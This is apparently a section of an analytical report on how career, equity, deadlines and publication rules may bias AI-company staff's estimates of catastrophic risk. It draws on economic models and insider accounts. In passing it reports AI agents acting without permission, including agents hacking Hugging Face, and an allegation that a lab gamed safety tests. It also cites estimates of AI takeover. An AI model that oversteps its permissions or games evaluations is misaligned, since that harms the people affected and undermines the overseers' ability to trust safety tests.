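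### Yes-men, coarse answers and sincere denial

The employee in the first model shades their estimate because colleagues want to launch. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast describes a pressure that exists even when nobody wants a particular answer. A firm that cannot measure a worker's output must rely on a supervisor's opinion of it. The supervisor will tend to think well of findings that match their own, so the worker has a reason to guess what the supervisor believes and adjust their findings towards it.

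To adapt the first model, replace *bq* with *c*(*q* − *m*)², where *m* is the supervisor's view and *c* is the cost of disagreeing with it. The best report becomes a weighted average:

*q* = (*ap* + *cm*)/(*a* + *c*)

If employees give their own belief and their supervisor's equal weight, an employee who believes the risk is 5% reports 3% to a supervisor who believes 1%, and 12.5% to one who believes 20%. Yes-men therefore understate the risk only when their supervisor's estimate is lower than their own. They also make supervisors overconfident, because a supervisor who hears similar answers from ten people may take them for independent opinions when half of each answer is the supervisor's own view.

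Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up performance pay to keep its workers honest, and that conformity tends to push decisions towards the top. Anthropic moved a decision towards the top between February and April, from a staff vote to the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, though there is no evidence that a fear of yes-men prompted the change. Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a carefully designed contract can make a worker both exert effort and report truthfully, so conformity isn't inevitable even in theory. But a company would have to write such a contract deliberately, and ordinary performance reviews are closer to what Prendergast had in mind.

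*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different things. The sender faces no direct penalty for any message, and nobody can verify it. In this model, the sender reveals only which range the truth lies in, even if a more exact message is possible.

Suppose a risk score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The employee knows the score and wants the manager to act as if it were ten points lower. The manager knows about this preference but not the score. The most informative arrangement that neither side has a reason to change uses just two messages, "low" for scores below 70 and "high" for the rest. The manager treats "low" as 35 and "high" as 85, the middle of each range. An employee who sees a score of exactly 70 wants the manager to act on 60, which is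 25 points from both 35 and 85, so either message is equally good. The employee prefers "low" for any score below 70 and "high" for any score above it. If the employee wanted the manager to act as if the score were 25 or more points lower, no message would carry any information.

METR advised Anthropic to let staff write down any percentage. This would help honest employees, but it would do much less for those who choose their words for effect, because they can choose a number just as easily.

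These theories assume that employees know what they believe and may report something else. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who distort their own beliefs. How they feel now depends partly on how they expect the future to go, so they have a motive to interpret and remember bad news in a comforting way. Denial can spread when one person's mistakes harm the others, because colleagues' recklessness makes the truth more painful to face. In an AI company, this could lead employees to report low estimates that they sincerely believe, which a promise of anonymity would not correct.

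### What other industries have measured

The best evidence on whether optimism helps a career comes from stock analysts, because they make thousands of dated forecasts that others can check. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied the earnings forecasts of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked analysts' moves between the ten most prestigious houses and the rest. They compared each analyst with others covering the same companies, and counted a forecast as optimistic if it was above the consensus.

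The most accurate tenth of analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious brokerage, and the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to move down. But among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious brokerages moved up in a given year, and being among the most optimistic added roughly 2.5 percentage points to that chance. The gain from optimism looks larger than the gain from accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

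Commercial interest seems to have strengthened the pattern. When analysts covered a company whose stock market listing their own brokerage had recently managed, accuracy mattered less for keeping a prestigious job and optimism mattered more, though the statistical evidence for both differences is fairly weak. Accuracy also mattered less after 1995, during the boom in technology shares. Optimism appeared to be rewarded more in those years, but that could be chance. Hong and Kubik found similar but smaller effects in how brokerages chose which of their analysts covered the most important companies.

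Companies publish their earnings every quarter, so everyone could see how accurate the analysts had been, yet analysts were still rewarded for optimism. In terms of the model, *b* mattered even though *a* was fairly large. Nobody can check an AI employee's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, which makes the comparison worrying. But brokerage houses earned money when analysts talked up a share, whereas an AI company whose safety evaluator calls everything safe would struggle to convince regulators, outside reviewers or its own board to trust the evaluations. The study shows that a labour market can reward optimism at a given level of accuracy, but not that the labour market for AI staff does so.

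The space shuttle case is closer to this report's subject, but its method is weaker. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, and in an appendix to its report he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

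Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep the money coming, or may have sincerely believed it because they were out of touch with their engineers. The first would be understatement, and the second is closer to denial as Bénabou describes it. The gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates does not show which explanation is correct.

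Banks provide some evidence on what helps. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk managers. The score included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk managers and lend carefully, so the managers may not explain all of the difference. Still, the facts behind the score are easy to observe, and an AI developer could publish the same facts about the person who signs its risk reports.

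### What shares are worth to the people who estimate the risk

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Their combined holdings were worth $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Early hires pull that average up. Cameron also reports an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, so a typical holding is probably nearer $10 million.

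A hypothetical employee started with 100,000 shares, which were worth $8.83 million before tax two days into trading, when the price was $88.30. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. This employee sold 10,000 shares at once and plans to sell 35,000 after the results. The employee is now asked to estimate the risk from a new model, and a high estimate might delay its launch. If a delay took 5% off the share price (an invented figure), the loss would be about $4.42 a share.

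| Effect of the delay on the share price | Cost to the employee if the launch slips | Expected cost if the estimate has a 1% chance of causing the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers before the employee can sell | $0 | $0 |
| Still down when the employee sells 35,000 shares | About $155,000 | About $1,550 |
| Permanently down, on all 90,000 remaining shares | About $397,000 | About $3,970 |

The right-hand column is probably the relevant one for any one of 16 survey respondents, and a few thousand dollars is little to someone with $8 million in shares. Ordinary trading changes the value of those shares by far more. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the end of the second day. That 21% drop took about $2.1 million off the value of 90,000 shares. The article attributed the risk of further falls to the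 billions of shares that insiders will become free to sell.

Equity therefore creates the strongest pressure on the people who approve the estimate. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth about $19.9 billion, according to Fore. Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, decides whether to approve the risk report. A 5% fall in the value of his shares would cost him nearly $1 billion on paper, and his decision alone can cause the delay. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut his personal loss to about $200 million, but a founder may also care about the causes that would have received the rest of the money.

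A delay just before a share sale date costs an employee more than the same delay just after it. MarketWatch describes a schedule that releases further shares roughly every two weeks after each set of results. Outsiders who read the schedule still cannot tell which employees plan to sell.

Equity also rewards caution up to a point, because shareholders lose money when a model causes a scandal. Suppose a serious incident would permanently cut the share price by 30% and a delay would permanently cut it by 5%. An employee who holds shares is then better off financially with a delay only if the release adds more than a one-in-six chance of such an incident. Even for a catastrophe that destroyed the company, the threshold would still be 5%, because a shareholder can't lose more than the whole holding. The harm to everyone else has no such limit, and counting it can lower the threshold 500-fold,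 to the one in 10,000 of the earlier cost-benefit example.

A stock market listing does give companies one reason to be candid about risk. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks of their business in a prospectus, and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that for AI developers these might include existential risks. Investors can sue over a risk that a company knew about and hid. OpenAI is preparing its own listing, but Nolan reported in September that the date had slipped towards 2027. Its staff may therefore face a long period in which bad news about safety is especially unwelcome.

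The risk of losing shares is clearer for staff who leave than for staff who speak out. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Nolan reported, had been there for four. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left with no Anthropic shares but kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Daniel Kokotajlo had been ready to give up his OpenAI equity in 2024. Axios noted that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had usually worked there for years and had presumably kept their vested shares.

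An employee who gives a high estimate and stays at the company keeps vesting awards unless they are fired. Vesting may have a larger effect on who remains to give estimates. Generous unvested awards keep some worried employees at the company, where their estimates still count. When other worried employees leave anyway, the average estimate falls, just as it does when they refuse to answer.

### Launch dates and the time for testing

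A fixed launch date can lower an estimate without anyone misreporting it, because it limits what testers have time to find. Suppose ten of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a full round of testing detects nine of them while a hurried round detects three. After the full round, 91 models look clean and one of them is dangerous, or 1.1%. After the hurried round, 97 look clean and seven are dangerous, or 7.2%. An honest tester should give a higher estimate after a short test that found nothing than after a long one. If readers treat both as a pass, the short test makes the model look as safe as the long one would have, with much less work.

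Deadlines probably raise *b* as well, because a worrying estimate disrupts customers, advertising and colleagues' holidays if it arrives the night before launch, but only changes a plan if it arrives six months before.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had completed the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o in only about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about this for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson called the company's practices "really rigorous" and suggested that the description was unfair.

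That same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had earlier released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing a report that called the tool a frontier model. Nobody outside the company can use a report published after the launch to argue for a delay, even if the report is accurate. Faster testing is not necessarily worse, since automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks. Judging whether it is worse would require knowing how many known problems each version of the process catches, as in the example above.

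The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic hurried repairs to its testing software and released Opus 5 one day into the review of its test records, which suggests that deadlines mattered. But Nolan reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Both were also reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August. Coxon, who had good reason to mention corner-cutting if he had seen it, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a race would eventually force it to.

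### Does promotion favour optimists?

There appear to be no public data linking AI company employees' risk estimates to their promotions, and no developer seems to have published its criteria for promoting safety staff. The case that optimists get ahead at these companies rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

Outsiders can see only occasional job changes at the top. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in July 2024 and, according to Obsolete, moved him to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee said Mądry had been the only person in a safety role there with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare team, saying he wanted to get back to building things. Neither account mentions an unwelcome risk estimate, so they don't show that anyone was punished for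 one. But when the head of catastrophic risk changes twice in a year, staff lower down may suspect that such estimates can hurt a career, whatever the actual reasons for the changes.

OpenAI also told Obsolete that the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group rotates, with one-year terms. Rotation brings in new perspectives, but it also means that whoever chairs the group will soon need another job in the company, possibly under someone whose launch they delayed.

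A proper test would need the company's own records of employees' risk estimates and later promotions. It would also need more people than the 16 or 18 in Anthropic's surveys. If 10% of unworried employees are promoted in a year, a study would need about 200 worried and 200 unworried employees to have an 80% chance of detecting that the worried ones are promoted at twice that rate. Detecting that they are promoted at half that rate would take more people. A company of 5,300 could run such a study.

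Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios quotes him as saying that this holds "in general", and Nolan notes that he was writing in a personal capacity. His statement is evidence against the idea that optimists get promoted. If companies promoted people for playing down the danger, one would expect senior staff to be less concerned, as at NASA. Marks gave no figures and may have been generalising from the people he knows, but he works at Anthropic and had no obvious reason to invent the pattern.

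Senior staff could be more worried than junior staff even if promotion favours optimists, because senior people tend to have joined earlier. Suppose a company hired 100 people in its first years, 80 of them worried about catastrophe, and later hired 1,000 more, 300 of them worried. It promotes 50% of the worried staff and 60% of the others from the early group, and 2% of the worried and 4% of the others from the later group. The unworried are promoted at a higher rate in both groups, yet 53% of the senior staff are worried, against 33% of the junior staff. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Anthropic began as a small company of people unusually concerned about safety and has grown very fast, so the example is plausible.

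Senior staff may also be freer to say what they think. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that brokerage houses were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for forecasts far from the consensus, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. If AI companies are similar, a junior researcher who privately puts the risk at 20% has more reason to keep quiet than a director with the same belief and $100 million in shares. Marks would then be observing a difference in what people say rather than in what they believe. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. This suggests that speaking up in a large group is not too risky, though giving a lone answer on a form is much riskier.

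Or senior employees may know more. They are more likely to have seen unreleased models and incidents the company has not yet disclosed, so their concern may be a reasonable response to the evidence. Under Prendergast's theory, ambitious people at a company whose chief executive talks openly about catastrophe might instead learn to sound worried too.

Marks was talking about AI that could cause extinction within the next few years. A senior employee can, like Hubinger, worry about that and still rate the risk from present models as low. Launch dates and share prices bear mostly on that rating, and Marks's remark gives no information about it.

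## What do insiders' accounts and publication rules show?

Marks is one of the few people who have publicly described the danger of their employer's work while still employed there. Most people who have given such accounts had already resigned or been dismissed. These accounts are the closest thing outsiders have to testimony about how AI developers respond to high risk estimates, though contracts, publication rules and fear of dismissal affect who speaks.

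### Warnings in 2024

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department. It had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and it quoted lab staff without naming them. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one person described a lax approach to safety at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed the lab was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them.

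Gladstone also asked staff privately for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. CNN reported that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and that Gladstone considered them informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but that outcome was only 1.2 times as likely under the 4% estimate as under the 20% estimate (0.96/0.8), so it is weak evidence for the lower figure.

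Gladstone's chief executive told TIME that many of these employees expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. That gives even someone who cares only about safety a reason not to go public. Suppose an employee who doesn't go public has a 10% chance of making each of the next five launches safer, while one who does has a 30% chance of making the next launch safer and no influence over the others. The first employee makes 0.5 launches safer on average, and the second makes 0.3 safer. The argument fails if the first employee also keeps quiet inside the company to protect that influence, because then they don't make any launches safer.

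Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information, citing a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders can't check whether his concerns led to his firing.

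Daniel Kokotajlo's case is closer to the subject of risk estimates, because his work at OpenAI included forecasting AI progress. He told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman seemed to agree but that little changed. He did not accuse anyone of asking him to change a forecast. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company and was a condition of keeping his vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

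Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in May, and the company dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to a later article in The Next Web. Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but never delivered it, Fortune reported. Too little computing power can distort a risk estimate in the same way as too little testing time. Leike went on to lead safety research at Anthropic.

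In June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

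All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, whereas five of the seven former ones gave theirs. The only other current employee to sign, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, used his name and said he had nothing particular to warn about. The four current OpenAI employees evidently thought that giving their names would harm them, though four people can't represent a whole company.

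Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected strongly to the demand about confidential information. He wrote that staff had always been free to discuss p(doom) in public, and that the labs' leaders had supported this as long as nobody gave away secrets. He argued that if safety staff could disclose whatever they felt morally obliged to, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. That would also make their risk estimates worse, since they would know less about what the company is about to launch.

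### Warnings in 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child exploitation safeguards. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned the next month with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew reported that he was worried about several connected crises, with AI only one of them, and had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". He could have meant pressure on risk assessments or on something else.

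Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote, as Axios reported, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. That describes what they tell journalists, and they may be franker in internal reports. Coxon's time at Anthropic was also short, though he presumably heard such talk at OpenAI too.

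Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of above 10% in reply to Coxon's post. He also said that Coxon was right about what staff believe, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks added his remark about seniority. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not a company forecast. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* published a statement in which Anthropic did not dispute the figure. A spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy.

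Coxon became more specific after he left. He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). At a New York City Council hearing in October, he said that on the current path, humanity had a more than 50% chance of losing control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the same hearing that AI had about a one-in-three chance of taking over civilisation, as 高 reported in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*. Policy chiefs and other executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appeared by video link, reportedly after council members threatened subpoenas.

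David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, so he was unusually well placed to know how the company words its conclusions about risk. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Press accounts of the essay mention haste and a lack of outside expertise, but no pressure to soften a finding.

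OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week, it had cancelled the launch of a version of Astra that failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. At least one unwelcome result therefore reached the people who decide on launches and changed their decision.

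Also that week, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules more than once, but it did not publish details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

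The three gave their own accounts on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had received this access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and wrote that the firings had made colleagues "afraid to speak".

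NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the three employees' recommendations, that it would keep working with outside evaluators, and that the violations went beyond contact with one such group. METR declined to comment. Without details of the violations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished ordinary contact with a reviewer or a real breach of its rules.

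The firings may discourage staff from speaking frankly, whatever the reason for them. Suppose an employee thinks there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI fired the three for being open with outsiders and that, if it did, speaking frankly to METR carries a one-in-ten chance of being fired too. With $3 million in unvested awards at stake, frankness has an expected cost of $100,000. In the earlier example, a high estimate that had a 1% chance of delaying a launch cost the employee at most about $4,000 through the share price. OpenAI could reduce the fear by telling staff exactly which actions broke the rules, although privacy law and the risk of a lawsuit may limit what it can tell them.

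### How publication rules affect an estimate

Confidentiality terms usually let employees state a number but not the evidence behind it. A researcher may tell the public "above 10%" without being able to describe the unreleased test that raised the figure from 5%. Readers then can't tell whether an estimate is based on new evidence or reflects a pessimistic temperament. Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" for a similar reason. Employees who want their estimates taken seriously are tempted to reveal the evidence, and they risk being fired if they do.

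Non-disparagement agreements are more one-sided, because they forbid criticism and permit praise. Vox revealed OpenAI's version in May 2024. New employees signed papers saying they would lose their equity, including vested equity, unless they signed a release within 60 days of leaving. The release OpenAI gave them when they left banned them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning the agreement. OpenAI also controlled the occasional sales at which staff could turn their equity into cash, so even people who kept their equity had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

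Such an agreement is more misleading when it is secret. Suppose 30% of former employees have serious concerns. If half of them speak out when they are free to, about 18% of the people who stay silent are worried. If an agreement means that only 5% of them speak out, about 29% of the silent are worried. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the agreement. Otherwise they will take the silence as more reassuring than it is.

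OpenAI changed its terms within days of the Vox report. Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, though Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing agreements unless the clause applied to both sides. Its memo did not mention access to share sales. Former employees have clearly spoken more freely since then, but AI has also become more alarming and more newsworthy, so the new terms may not explain much of the change.

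Companies also review what their researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AI as capable as people, resigned in October 2024 and gave publication limits as one reason. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but found the limits had become too tight for him.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks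 papers about security flaws. A wish to avoid trouble would explain both decisions better than a wish to hide danger, but it would still keep evidence about risk from the public.

A six-month delay matters in this field. If Anthropic had held back a finding about Opus 4.6 for that long, outsiders would have seen it only after the company had released several newer models.

A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the economic research team, left in September 2025 and, according to The American Bazaar, told colleagues that the company had become more reluctant to publish work critical of AI use. Wired reported in December that he had described a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research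 on them, because it was bringing the technology into the world. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had widened its economic research. The dispute was not about catastrophic risk, but a researcher who sees managers resist unfavorable findings about jobs may expect at least as much resistance to high estimates of extinction risk.

A stock market listing also makes companies more cautious about what staff say publicly. US securities law limits what a company may publish to promote its shares before selling them, and lawyers often respond by telling staff to say as little as possible. According to Nolan, Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, so Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings while the company was preparing to sell shares. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that companies preparing to list spend money to prevent headlines about such warnings. Marks's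 note that he was speaking in a personal capacity may have been a precaution. Once the shares are trading, an employee who reveals an undisclosed safety incident may also move the price, which gives companies another reason to keep the evidence for a risk estimate private.

Legal risk can affect estimates that nobody means to publish. In a lawsuit, an email estimating a 20% chance of a serious incident could become evidence that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise staff to discuss such numbers aloud or to write "elevated" instead. No public account shows an AI developer giving this advice about catastrophic risk, but such advice is common at other companies that expect to be sued.

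### How far the accounts can be trusted

Only some of the insiders gave a probability, and they gave it for different events.

| Who | Position at the time | Event and time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who spoke to Gladstone | Employed, anonymous | Incident with global and irreversible effects, during 2024 | 4% to 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity, no date | 70% |
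| Evan Hubinger | Employed at Anthropic | AI kills all humans, within a decade | Above 10% |
| Jacob Coxon | Had left Anthropic | Humanity loses control of AI on the current path, no date | Above 50% |
| Alex Turner | Had left Google DeepMind | AI takes over civilisation, no date | About a third |

The three people who had left gave the highest figures. This could be because employers make staff understate their estimates, but there are two more ordinary explanations. The leavers were answering broader questions, because their estimates had no end date and covered losing control of AI, which need not kill everyone. The most worried employees are also the most likely to leave. The anonymous figures complicate the pattern further, because a 4% chance every year comes to about 34% over a decade. Even the least worried of Gladstone's respondents may therefore have been as pessimistic as Turner.

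To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the same person's answers to the same question before and after leaving. Coxon's colleagues may know what he used to say at work, but nobody has published it.

Public statements by departing employees can make a company's staff look far more worried than they are, because alarmed employees may be more likely to speak out when they leave. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are alarmed about catastrophe. Over a few years, 5% of the alarmed staff resign with a public warning, and 0.25% of the rest leave and publicly defend the company. The public then hears from ten alarmed leavers and two others, so more than 80% of the leavers it hears from are alarmed, compared with 20% of the original staff.

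Public departures are also a selective sample, so they are a poor guide to how many employees are worried. Some worried employees stay because they think they can do more good inside, as Gladstone's sources did. Others keep quiet because they signed an agreement or can't afford to lose their awards. A single honest former employee can still be a good witness to a particular event.

These insiders mostly say that companies ignored warnings, hurried or spent too little on safety. None of those named here says a manager told them to change a probability. The closest allegation is an anonymous claim to Gladstone that a lab gamed its tests, which would lower everyone's estimates without anyone having to lie. The best-documented case of alarming answers disappearing is the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey, which became public because Anthropic described it in its own system card.

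Staff may understate risks even if no insider has reported it. An employee who writes 2% instead of 5% without being told to has no order or incident to expose. That employee is also the person best able to report the distortion, and few people resign to disclose that they understated a risk.

The cases of Hubinger and Marks are the best evidence that staff can speak openly. Both warned of extinction while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and press reports from the following days mention no penalty for either. Two cases can't establish much, since even a company that punished half of such people would spare both one time in four. Outsiders also wouldn't notice a mild penalty, such as a smaller bonus. And senior researchers whom competitors would hire are safer than most of their colleagues.

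Managers have less reason to mind this kind of estimate, because a forecast about the next decade doesn't delay next month's launch. Leaders at both companies give similar warnings themselves. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors. The disputed firings at OpenAI followed more specific disagreements about the company's security, a planned product and contact with an outside reviewer. Staff at an AI developer may therefore be quite free to say that AI could kill everyone, but much less free to say that a particular safeguard is failing.

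One innocent explanation for this difference is that specific warnings rely on confidential details, so the people who give them are more likely to break a rule that the company would enforce anyway. The comparison also mixes two companies, since the tolerated warnings came mainly from Anthropic and the disputed firings from OpenAI. A fairer test would check whether a single company gave the same punishment to employees who broke an information rule to raise an alarm and to those who broke the same rule for other reasons.

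A survey could show how common the fear is, but no AI developer appears to have published one that asks staff whether they feel free to raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Gladstone's interviews do not show this, because many of the 200 experts were from outside the labs and they were not chosen at random. Petitions do not help much either, because they leave out everyone who was too frightened to sign.

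At a company the size of Anthropic, a random sample of 400 employees would measure the share who feel unsafe to within about five percentage points if everyone answered. The survey should have separate questions about warnings about future AI and evidence that might delay a launch. An outside organisation should hold the answers, and nearly everyone sampled would need to reply. If 300 people replied and 30% of them felt unsafe, the true share among the 400 could be anything from 22.5% to 47.5%, because the 100 who did not reply might all feel safe or all feel unsafe.

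## Who gains from a high estimate?

Critics of AI companies often complain that employees and executives exaggerate the danger of AI because they benefit from alarm. Ough reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026) that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, wrote that "the groundwork for this psy op" had long been in preparation.

The earlier model of shading also applies when higher estimates please people instead of annoying them. With the same numbers as before, an employee who believes the risk is 5% reports 8%, and one who believes it is 0.1% reports 3.1%, which is 31 times too high. A preference for high estimates can therefore greatly inflate the small estimates for present models, just as pressure to launch can reduce them to zero.

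### What an alarmed employee might gain

A safety team is likely to get more staff and computing power if its managers think the company's models are dangerous. A team leader who wants ten more researchers has a reason to call the risk large, and may be slow to report that last year's safeguards worked.

The best-known case does not fit this theory well. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the most extreme danger, yet the company never gave it the computing power it had promised, and then dissolved it. Platformer's June 2024 article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest and cut their funding, then eliminate their team in a reorganisation when some of them speak out. That is a journalist's impression of a few public quarrels, and private warnings might still win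 a team money even if public ones lead to cuts. A company could test the theory by comparing each team's estimates with its budget the following year.

A high estimate also protects its author from blame. Colleagues soon forget a warning about something that never happened, but they will remember who called a model safe if it later attacks a hospital. This protection is limited because managers have more reason to check a warning that would delay a launch than a reassurance. An employee whose warnings repeatedly prove unfounded when checked will lose influence over later launches.

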